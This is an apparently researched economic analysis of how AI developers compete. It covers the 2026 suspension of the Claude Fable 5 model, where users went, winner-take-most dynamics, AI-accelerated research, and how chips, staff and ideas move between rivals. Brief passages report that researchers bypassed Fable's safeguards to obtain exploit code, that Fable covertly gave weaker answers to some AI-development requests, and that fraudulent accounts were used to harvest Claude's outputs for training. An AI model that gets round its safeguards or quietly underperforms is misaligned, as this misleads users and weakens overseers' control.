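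Business spending in 2026 suggests the same thing. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, tracks what American firms pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the effective price per million tokens at $0.68 in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Frontier models' share of tokens had fallen from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, and some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Fortune (2026) that tokens were starting to be priced more like a commodity. In 2025, by contrast, Demirer and colleagues found the average price per token fairly steady, because buyers kept moving up to better models. Ramp's customers are a different sample from OpenRouter's, but buyers seem less willing to trade up than they were.

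This evidence makes a high leakage rate plausible for routine work. It is weaker evidence that users would move easily between AI companies, since the cheaper models that drove the growth in Ramp's data were largely OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. A customer who moves from Fable to Sonnet saves money but stays with Anthropic. Only 6.4% of the businesses that spent on AI used the routing platforms that offer open models. Switching can still take work even when models share an interface, because developers tune their prompts and tools to a particular model, as Lisk points out.

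The models also still differ in their strengths. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's strengths across eight categories after allowing for its overall level. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models tended to do better at creative writing and long conversations than at coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's formed another cluster. A user who lost Claude might therefore find OpenAI's models a closer match than Google's, even if Google ranked higher overall. But the differences between developers were shrinking later in the period, and Raman and colleagues caution that differences in ratings may not matter much to users in practice.

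### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government order took a leading model off the market at a few hours' notice. Economists call an event like this a natural experiment, because the product disappears for reasons unrelated to its sales.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The order arrived in a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed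 the letter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post about Anthropic's statement, recorded losing access at 9:59 p.m. The error message he received directed him to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that remained on sale.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of global access on 1 July.

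The dispute itself centered on a claim about replacement. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which covered only one technique. It also claimed that Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable, was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By its own account, then, rivals could replace the ability the Amazon researchers had found but not the most dangerous one.

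#### Where the users went

No public figures appear to track daily use across developers during the suspension. The monthly figures show no large move away from Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that the share of American businesses paying for Anthropic's products rose from about 42.4% in June to 43.5% in July, while OpenAI's share rose from about 39.5% to 39.7%. An earlier edition of Ramp's index, which AI Directory reported in the spring, put Anthropic at 34.4% and OpenAI at 32.3%, though Ramp may have changed its sample or method since then. These figures count paying firms, so they would miss a firm that moved half its work to OpenAI for three weeks but kept its Anthropic subscription.

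According to a press report, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Some customers may have gone to rivals or waited. But Fable was by far Anthropic's most expensive model, so growth would have slowed even if every user had switched to an older Claude.

Purchases after the model's return suggest that the experiment was small. Ramp found that in the following month Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that its share of spending had stalled at 11%. Willison (2026) reproduced another Ramp breakdown, for July, in which Opus 4.8 made up 28.0% of Anthropic spending and Fable 8.0%. If Fable's share of tokens in June was close to 6%, Anthropic would have lost only about 6% of its volume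 even if every Fable user had moved to a competitor. That is too little to stand out in monthly figures for a market growing this fast.

Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have built anything that depended on it. AI Central's *Grounded* recounts that many developers were already angry with Anthropic because the company had made Fable give weaker answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic apologised within two days. Some users may have been leaving out of anger, while others had reason to wait because Anthropic had promised to restore the model as soon as possible. When Fable came back, it had usage limits and a stricter filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often, so July is a poor comparison.

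#### What rivals did

An oil producer will usually try to sell more when a competitor shuts down, but OpenAI was not free to do so. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI did not release it more widely until July, so during at least part of the suspension, users who wanted a new frontier model could not easily get one from OpenAI either.

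The order gave other developers reason for caution too. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. There is no good evidence that any company rushed out a model to fill the gap.

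Competition did increase in July, after Fable returned. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) linked the extension to pressure from the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol and from budget models by Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The press report on Anthropic's revenue also said that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to date, and attributed the rise to the launch of GPT-5.6. This is good evidence that customers will pay for a strong, cheaper rival, but it is little evidence of where they go when a model disappears.

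Users would have been less likely to move to rivals during the suspension because older Claude models stayed available, the model was expected back, and the government was restraining OpenAI at the same time. If a company closed voluntarily, its customers would have no older model to return to and its rivals would face no such restraint. Any shift to rivals in June is therefore likely smaller than the shift a closure would cause.

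#### Better data on second choices

Some companies already hold records that could answer much of this question. Ramp tracks daily token use for some of its customers, so it could compare what the firms using Fable on 11 June bought in the following two weeks with what similar firms bought. OpenRouter lets developers specify a fallback model for when their first choice is unavailable, which comes close to showing where they would go. Fallback lists and ordinary outages would cover many more models than one government order did, although a firm's fallback for an hour's outage may differ from its choice after a permanent closure. A developer that argues rivals would serve its users could ask for these figures and count customers who fall back on another of its own models separately from those who go to a competitor.

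## Checking whether one developer takes most of the market

Diversion ratios estimate where a developer's users would go, but the rival that receives them may gain more than extra customers. In a winner-take-most market, where a small lead is enough to win most of the returns, one rival could take over nearly all of a departing leader's position. Otherwise, the users spread out among several rivals and none gains a lasting hold on the market.

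### How a small lead grows

One addition to the logit model shows the difference. Suppose there are two developers, and users like a product more when other people already use it. Write s for the leader's share of users, d for its advantage in average appeal, and β for the strength of the pull of popularity. Then

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−d − β(2s − 1))).

The term 2s − 1 is the leader's share minus its rival's. The share s is on both sides because popularity attracts users, who add to the popularity. Take an invented lead of d = 0.2, which is a small one:

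| Pull of popularity (β) | Leader's share of users |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 90% |
| 3 | 95% or 10% |

When β is 3, the market can settle in two ways. The better product gets 95% of the market if it started with most of the users, but only 10% if its rival did. In such a market, a developer that paused for a long time might never win its users back, because those who left would lead the rest to switch too.

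The number β can stand for anything that makes a developer more attractive because it is large. Nobody has measured β for AI, so the evidence has to come from market shares and what is known about each possible cause.

### Shares of use

The public figures on market share conflict. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), which used estimates from the web traffic firm Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of browser visits to AI assistants fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gained most of what it lost. ChatGPT's visits rose slightly, from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September, but its rivals grew much faster. The fall may have stopped by the summer, since The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* put the share at 53.7% in the spring.

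Figures for mobile apps disagree more. Fortune (2026) reported estimates by the data firm Apptopia in which ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while the share of Grok, xAI's assistant, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, described a study of worldwide app use up to December 2025 that put ChatGPT's share at roughly 79%. The figures may differ because one source counted people and the other counted how often they used the apps.

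The marketing agency Graphite put ChatGPT's share of AI assistant traffic at 81.4% for July to September 2026, counting both websites and apps, according to the Russian-language report *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Graphite also used Similarweb's data, but it counted about 61 billion ChatGPT visits in September, ten times the number made through browsers. It covered only six assistants, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, and its method may miss people who use Gemini inside Android or Google Search.

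| What the figures count | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser visits (Infobae) | October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Browser visits (Infobae) | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Mobile apps (Fortune) | January 2025 | 69.1% | 14.7% | – |
| Mobile apps (Fortune) | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | – |
| Mobile apps (Robert H. Smith School of Business) | Data to December 2025 | 79% | 12% | Under 1% |
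| Websites and apps (*ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*) | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |

Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated. Measured by browser visits, this number rose for AI assistants from about 1.9 in October 2025 to 2.6 in September 2026, but on Graphite's figures it was 1.5. The market is concentrated by all of these measures, but it became less so in both series that track it over time.

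A large market share does not prove that a small lead produced it. ChatGPT still has the most users even though models from Anthropic and Google led the general rankings in November. That would fit the last row of the invented table, where a product that started first stays ahead of a better one. But if popularity attracted users that strongly, Gemini could hardly have doubled its share of visits in a year, or Claude quadrupled its share.

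### Shares of revenue

Revenue is distributed differently from use because Anthropic earns most of its money from companies that pay for what they use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed before its public offering in November. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, and $33.24 billion over the first nine months of the year. That implies about $4.8 billion in the first quarter, more than the $4.59 billion that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives for all of 2025. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year.

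Figures for OpenAI are harder to compare. Most are annualised run rates from press reports, some based on unnamed sources, and companies usually don't have run rates or quarterly results audited. The best like-for-like comparison is Ramp's July count of paying American businesses, in which Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic can evidently compete for the lead among business customers with less than a tenth of assistant visits.

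Those customers can also leave. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue over the nine months, or roughly $8 billion, and the company warned investors that large customers might reduce or stop their spending. In coding, a modest lead may win a few very large contracts, but falling slightly behind could lose them just as quickly, which makes the revenue less secure than a monopolist's.

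### Network effects and learning from users

Direct network effects, like those of a telephone, seem weak for AI assistants. A person who asks one to check a contract gains little from the millions of other people using it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat tools, contrasts assistants with social networks on this point. Over four in five of its respondents used at least two assistants, and more than half used three or more. These were active users, so the general public probably uses fewer. Satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was almost the same, between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5.

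Network effects can also work through compatibility. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) notes that people weigh a new product against staying in an ecosystem whose tools and habits they already know. If software makers built their tools for the most popular model first, other models would be less useful. For now, routing services such as OpenRouter limit this effect.

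Learning from user data is a stronger candidate. More users give a developer more examples of what works, which improve the model and attract more users, a cycle that economists call a *data flywheel*. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the outcome as depending on how strongly use improves quality, divided by how fast the data lose their value. Above a critical level, the industry tips towards a natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. The paper argues that developers once relied on fixed public data, which favoured competition, and that training on human feedback and on data made by other models pushes the industry past that level.

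The market's record so far is hard to square with this argument. ChatGPT has had the most users for years, so OpenAI should have received the most useful feedback and pulled ahead. Instead, rivals with far fewer users overtook it on general tests. Raman and colleagues found that the leading developers' ratings have moved closer together. They suggest that public rankings give every developer a shared target, which may help followers catch up, but they warn that cause and effect are especially difficult to separate here. Feedback may matter more in narrow areas like coding, where a model's mistakes are easy to detect, but the record does not support a feedback loop strong enough to make one company dominant in every area.

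### Switching costs and stored context

An assistant that keeps a person's past conversations, preferences and files becomes harder to leave. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) examines how firmly users stay with one product. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population of AI users.

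| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Of past-month users, share for whom it is the main one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12% |

The last column is the second divided by the first. ChatGPT reaches only slightly more people than Gemini, but far more of its users make it their main assistant. Habit, stored context or better quality could each explain that, and a single survey is not enough to separate their effects.

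The survey also found that a developer can have a large share of one kind of task. Claude was the main choice for 33% of people's coding tasks, close behind ChatGPT at 39% and well ahead of Gemini at 15%. About 43% of users deliberately used different assistants for different kinds of task. These users have less to lose when one supplier leaves, because they already use another. Zou drew the sample from an online panel, and the results depend on the population she matched it to. Weighting to all American adults would have put ChatGPT at 52% and Gemini at 31%.

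Businesses face a different cost when they switch models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that builds an application on another company's model. As the application gains users, the company learns the model's strengths and failures, so it can adapt that model, or a later one from the same family, more cheaply. If it switched to a rival's model, it would have to redo part of that work.

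In their theoretical model, the developer chooses its price and how much technical information to publish. If the customer learns little that is specific to the developer's AI, the developer charges a high price, publishes everything, and accepts that the customer will leave. If this learning matters more, the developer keeps the price high but withholds information, because published details also make a rival's AI easier to adopt. When this learning matters most, the developer lowers its early price so the customer gains experience, then earns the money back later.

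The developer loses this hold to the extent that customers can carry their experience over to another model. Xu and colleagues don't estimate how much carries over. If little does, customers of a developer that closes lose work they have paid for, even if a rival serves all their requests and a leakage rate therefore counts those requests as fully replaced.

### Training costs and distribution

A developer pays the same for research and training whether a million people or a billion use the model. If two developers each spend $10 billion on a model, the cost per customer is $100 for one with 100 million customers and $500 for one with 20 million. At equal prices, the larger company has $400 more per customer to spend on its next model or on price cuts. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) lists training costs, scarce data and competition for talent among the forces that favour a few dominant companies.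 It also argues that users' preference for a single interface that does everything keeps better specialist models from finding customers.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. But part of that pays for serving customers, and those costs grow with use, so they give a large developer less of an advantage. A company without many customers can also raise money from investors. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its share sale and an accompanying private placement, far more than it earned in the year to September.

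Competitors can also avoid some of the cost by copying a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably included AI developers training on Claude's answers. High fixed costs therefore limit how many companies can stay at the frontier, but they do less to put one company ahead of the others.

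Another advantage for Google and Microsoft is that they can put an assistant into products people already use. Infobae calls Google's own products a decisive factor in Gemini's growth. Based on Zou's table, this seems to bring in users more easily than it keeps their loyalty. About as many people had used Copilot as Claude in the past month, but fewer made it their main assistant. Individuals bought only 28% of Copilot's paid plans, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's, and employers and schools provide most of the rest. Distribution matters for a withdrawal mainly because it indicates who could take in many users quickly, if they had the chips to serve them.

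### Why several developers have grown at once

A study by Daniel McCarthy and three colleagues, described by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, gives a reason why no developer has displaced the others. Every major launch they tracked between May 2023 and December 2025 coincided with growth across the market. ChatGPT won on scale, Google relied on its existing products, and Anthropic charged more, earning over 40 times as much per user as Gemini. But almost any launch would coincide with growth in a market growing that fast, so the study is better evidence that developers have coexisted than that launches caused the growth.

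In February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, a boycott called QuitGPT sent millions of users towards Claude. McCarthy said that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately afterwards while Anthropic's rose sharply. Users could evidently take up another assistant quickly, which suggests that switching is fairly easy, but many may have added Claude without dropping ChatGPT.

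McCarthy and his colleagues expect coexistence to become harder when growth slows, capital becomes scarce and users settle into habits. Large buyers may still prevent a monopoly, because they have reason to keep more than one supplier in business. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the American government deliberately keeps several suppliers in business, since it would have no leverage over a single capable one. The paper also claims that no company can take the whole market for models because models have become a commodity. The figures fit its conclusion about monopoly better than its claim that models are a commodity, since customers pay much more for some models than for others.

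### When AI speeds up AI research

So far, rivals have been able to catch up. That might change if AI systems could do much of the work of improving AI, because the developer with the best model would then also have the best system for doing that work.

Developers report rapid growth in their own use of AI. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of about eight times for the second quarter. Anthropic's researchers can't have become five times as productive in three months, so the figures probably measure different things, or the volume of code is a poor measure of progress. OpenAI reported that the share of its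 research computing used for coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, but this measures use of computing, not results.

Estimates of actual productivity are much lower. In a survey Anthropic published in April, its staff estimated that using Claude raised their productivity about fourfold, while technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. People often misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

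They then ask how large the gain would have to be for progress to speed up without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

(g_A / g_R) · r · c > 1.

- g_A is the growth rate of *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same capability.
- g_R is the growth rate of research effort, counting people and computing power together.
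- r is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests.
- c is the number of index points that developers gain when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1, and they estimate c at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself only if r is above 1/6.5, or about 15%, meaning that a model one point better would have to make research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

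The result depends heavily on the inputs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. If research effort is now growing faster, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the threshold would rise again. They expect the gain per point to keep growing, and describe their calculation as very rough. The calculation is reasonable evidence that AI research was not speeding itself up in this way by mid-2026, but it cannot rule out that happening soon.

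Fast progress alone would not show that AI improvements are compounding, because it can have other causes, such as more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and finds that improvements can start to compound before anyone sees an acceleration.

#### What acceleration would do to a lead

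Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, five months behind. If both gain one point of capability a month, the leader is five points ahead. If both improve three times as fast and the rival stays five months behind, the gap is 15 points, which may be enough for the leader to win most of the customers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power.

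Whether the lag in months also grows depends on how much rivals share in the leader's gains. If the leader sells its best model, rivals' engineers can use it to speed up their research too, but if it keeps the model for its own staff, only its own research speeds up. A developer that pauses public releases while its researchers go on using the new models may therefore lose customers and still extend its lead.

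A shortage of computing power could slow the loop, because researchers need it to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A leader with excellent AI researchers but too few chips would have to wait for results. Cunningham and colleagues also think acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than in all kinds of work at once. One developer might then pull far ahead in software while others stayed competitive elsewhere.

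### Present and future markets

The present market is not winner-take-most. Consumer chat comes closest, because ChatGPT may still have as much as four-fifths of all use. If OpenAI closed, it would leave enough users to change its rivals' prospects significantly, but the evidence on switching suggests that those users would divide among several companies, as business customers already do. If any one developer withdrew today, another would therefore be unlikely to gain a permanent hold on the market.

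The term would describe the market better if AI made AI research much faster and the leader kept most of the benefit to itself. Neither has clearly happened. If both did, a developer that withdrew a few months too early could affect who controls the most capable systems for years, even if its rivals had taken over every request it used to serve.

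## Tracing the chips, staff and knowledge that rivals would gain or lose

When a developer closes, it gives up its customers. It also frees chips, electricity, engineers' time and investors' money, which speeds up its competitors, but it stops supplying ideas they could copy, which slows them down.

The distinction between rival inputs and non-rival knowledge comes from the economist Paul Romer, whose work Jones reviews in *Paul Romer* (2019). Staff provide both. *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015) gives the example of a person who can solve differential equations, who cannot be in two places at once but can teach the skill to someone else without losing it. An engineer who joins a rival brings working hours that only the new employer can use and skills that colleagues can learn.

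A simple approximation puts the two effects together:

change in a rival's speed ≈ a · x − k.

Here x is the percentage increase in the rival's resources, a is the percentage of extra speed it gets from each 1% increase, and k is the percentage of its progress that depended on ideas only the withdrawing developer would have supplied. If a rival gets 20% more resources and a is 0.5, it gains 10% in speed before subtracting k. It ends up 6% faster if k is 4%, but 5% slower if k is 15%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good measurements of a or k, but there is useful evidence about both the gains and the losses.

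### Chips and electricity

The commodity model suits chips better than it suits AI models. Chips of the same type are interchangeable, companies rent them out at a market price, and a chip that one company gives up can go to another. The calculation is the oil calculation in reverse, because the company that leaves is a buyer. If it used to buy q chips, the price falls until suppliers produce only what the remaining buyers want:

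S(p) = D(p) − q.

Differentiating gives dp/dq = −1 / (S′ − D′), so the price falls by that much for each chip the developer stops buying. Multiplying the fall by the slope of demand gives the share of the freed chips that other buyers take up:

|ε| / (η + |ε|).

When an oil producer leaves, other producers replace η / (η + |ε|) of its output. With the average oil elasticities that Prest and colleagues used, other producers would replace 56% of the oil that a seller withheld, and other buyers would use 44% of the oil that a buyer gave up. In this model, the two shares always add up to 100%.

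If suppliers cannot change their output at all, η is zero and other buyers take up everything. Boeters and Bollen (2012) make this point about fossil fuels in *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures*. If supply were fixed, the price would fall until the world burned as much as it would have without the climate policy, and leakage would be "necessarily 100%".

For chips, the answer depends on how far ahead one looks. The elasticities in this table are invented.

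| Chips | Supply elasticity (η) | Demand elasticity (ε) | Share taken up by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already installed | 0 | −0.5 | 100% |
| For delivery within a year | 0.2 | −0.5 | 71% |
| For delivery in three years | 2 | −0.5 | 20% |
| For delivery in three years, if buyers respond strongly to price | 2 | −2 | 50% |

The first row probably describes the chips that a closing developer was using. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre. It estimates that electricity costs less than 10% of what an American AI data centre earns in a year, and less than 5% under its main assumptions. An owner would therefore keep renting out its chips even if rental prices fell steeply.

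Building new capacity takes much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time from project approval to running chips at about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany, although OpenAI got the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, working in 13. In the researchers' model, a one-year delay costs the American data centre about $550 million, more than it would lose if the electricity price doubled. Land, transformers and cooling equipment are in short supply as well as chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. A rival that took over a closed developer's site would get all of these and avoid most of the wait.

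Over several years, suppliers would build less if a large customer disappeared. This matters most when estimating what would have happened if a developer had never existed, because chipmakers and data centre owners would have had years to plan for lower demand. Rivals would then have gained only part of the capacity that developer uses.

The demand elasticity is also uncertain. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* argues, on theoretical grounds, that demand for computing responds very strongly to price, because cheaper AI leads software developers to build agents that use far more computing. If so, other buyers would take up much of the freed capacity even in the long run.

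One set of elasticities may not suit every size of withdrawal. Boeters and Bollen found that in the usual trade models, fuel supply becomes less responsive to price as a large group of countries cuts its emissions further, so each additional cut leaks more. Leakage was much steadier when they held the elasticity constant. They knew of no empirical study of whether the elasticity changes with output. Whether it was held constant made little difference for small groups with modest targets, so a single elasticity may be adequate for one developer's closure but would be riskier if several closed together.

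### A data centre that changed hands

In May 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which was absorbing his AI developer xAI, rented a data centre to a competitor, Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reported that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, within a month. Anthropic used the extra capacity to double Claude Code's usage limits for paying customers. Three months earlier, Musk had been publicly accusing Anthropic's AI of bias.

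Colossus 1 did not suit SpaceX's own work. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, the mixture of chip types made Colossus 1 a poor place to train a model but good enough for answering users' requests. Freed chips are therefore not always equally useful to every company. In this case they first let Anthropic answer more requests, although extra capacity for serving users can also let a company move its better chips to research.

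The arrangement had grown by late November, when Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that SpaceX was making more than half its money from these rentals while sidelining its own projects, such as Grok Imagine. This comes close to a partial withdrawal, and the chips went to two of the three leading developers, which fits the formula's prediction for a fixed stock of chips. However, one company's decisions cannot establish a general rule.

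If Anthropic closed, the chips it rents would return to their owners, at a speed that depends partly on the contracts. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) gave the original terms of the SpaceX deal as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. The deal later grew to a maximum value of $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which relays Reuters. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies two agreements in Anthropic's share prospectus, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. These terms are less flexible, because neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other. Unless the two companies agreed otherwise, Anthropic would keep paying for the chips into the spring of 2027.

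Some of the companies that supply Anthropic's computing capacity also compete with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists Anthropic's other arrangements in May, including up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon, 5 gigawatts with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, and $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. If Anthropic gave up this capacity, Google could use its share for its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft could rent theirs to OpenAI or to companies that do not develop AI. American export controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to get any of it, though Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that they can rent chips through the cloud or smuggle them.

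### Staff and investors

Staff are harder to transfer than chips. A researcher needs time to learn a new company's code and methods, and needs chips to test ideas. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. A rival that hired 100 researchers but got no extra chips might have to spread its existing computing power more thinly. Some people would leave the field. Those who chose their company for its position on safety might refuse to work for a competitor they considered careless. If 60 of every 100 researchers joined rivals and worked at 80% of their old productivity in the first year, rivals would gain the equivalent of 48 researchers that year.

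Most of those who stayed in the industry would probably go to the richest companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the American companies still pay about twice as much. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people move the other way, for example from OpenAI to the smaller French developer Mistral.

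The formula gives a very different answer for money. Even a large AI developer raises only a small share of the world's savings, so its closure would barely change the cost of capital for everyone else. This means η is very large, and rivals would take up almost none of the freed money because money was never scarce in the way that chips are. But this understates how much rivals would gain from investors who invest only in AI or who limit how much they hold in one industry. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November, and some of those investors would presumably have bought shares in competitors instead.

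The reason for a closure would also affect investment in rivals. If a developer closed because it thought the technology dangerous, investors might expect stricter regulation and put less into its rivals. They might equally expect the remaining developers to earn more. Either way, the money the developer had already spent would be gone.

### How rivals learn from a developer

Companies learn from each other in several ways, and a withdrawal affects each differently.

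AI companies read each other's papers. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with the most notable advances, including the design of modern language models and the scaling laws that predict how they improve with size. But DeepSeek, with much less computing power, also published methods that save computing, and large companies still follow the academic literature. Papers remain available after a company closes, so rivals would lose only the research it would have published later.

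Rivals can also learn from a product that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after someone showed it could be done. In late 2020 Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, without publishing the full method. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold knowing only the outline of the design. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

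Language models have a similar example. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind, about 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Developers of open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, though R1 did not fully catch up with o1. Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

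The speed of these responses suggests that OpenAI's announcement helped by showing rivals that the approach worked and was worth the computing power. But some of them may already have been working on it. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than the dates suggest.

#### Training on a rival's answers

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice loosely called *distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

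Anthropic has an interest in this account because it supports export controls and argues that copying makes them look less effective than they are. But Just Security reported that OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had harvested its models' answers. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, a White House memorandum of 23 April described campaigns on an "industrial scale" by foreign organisations based mainly in China.

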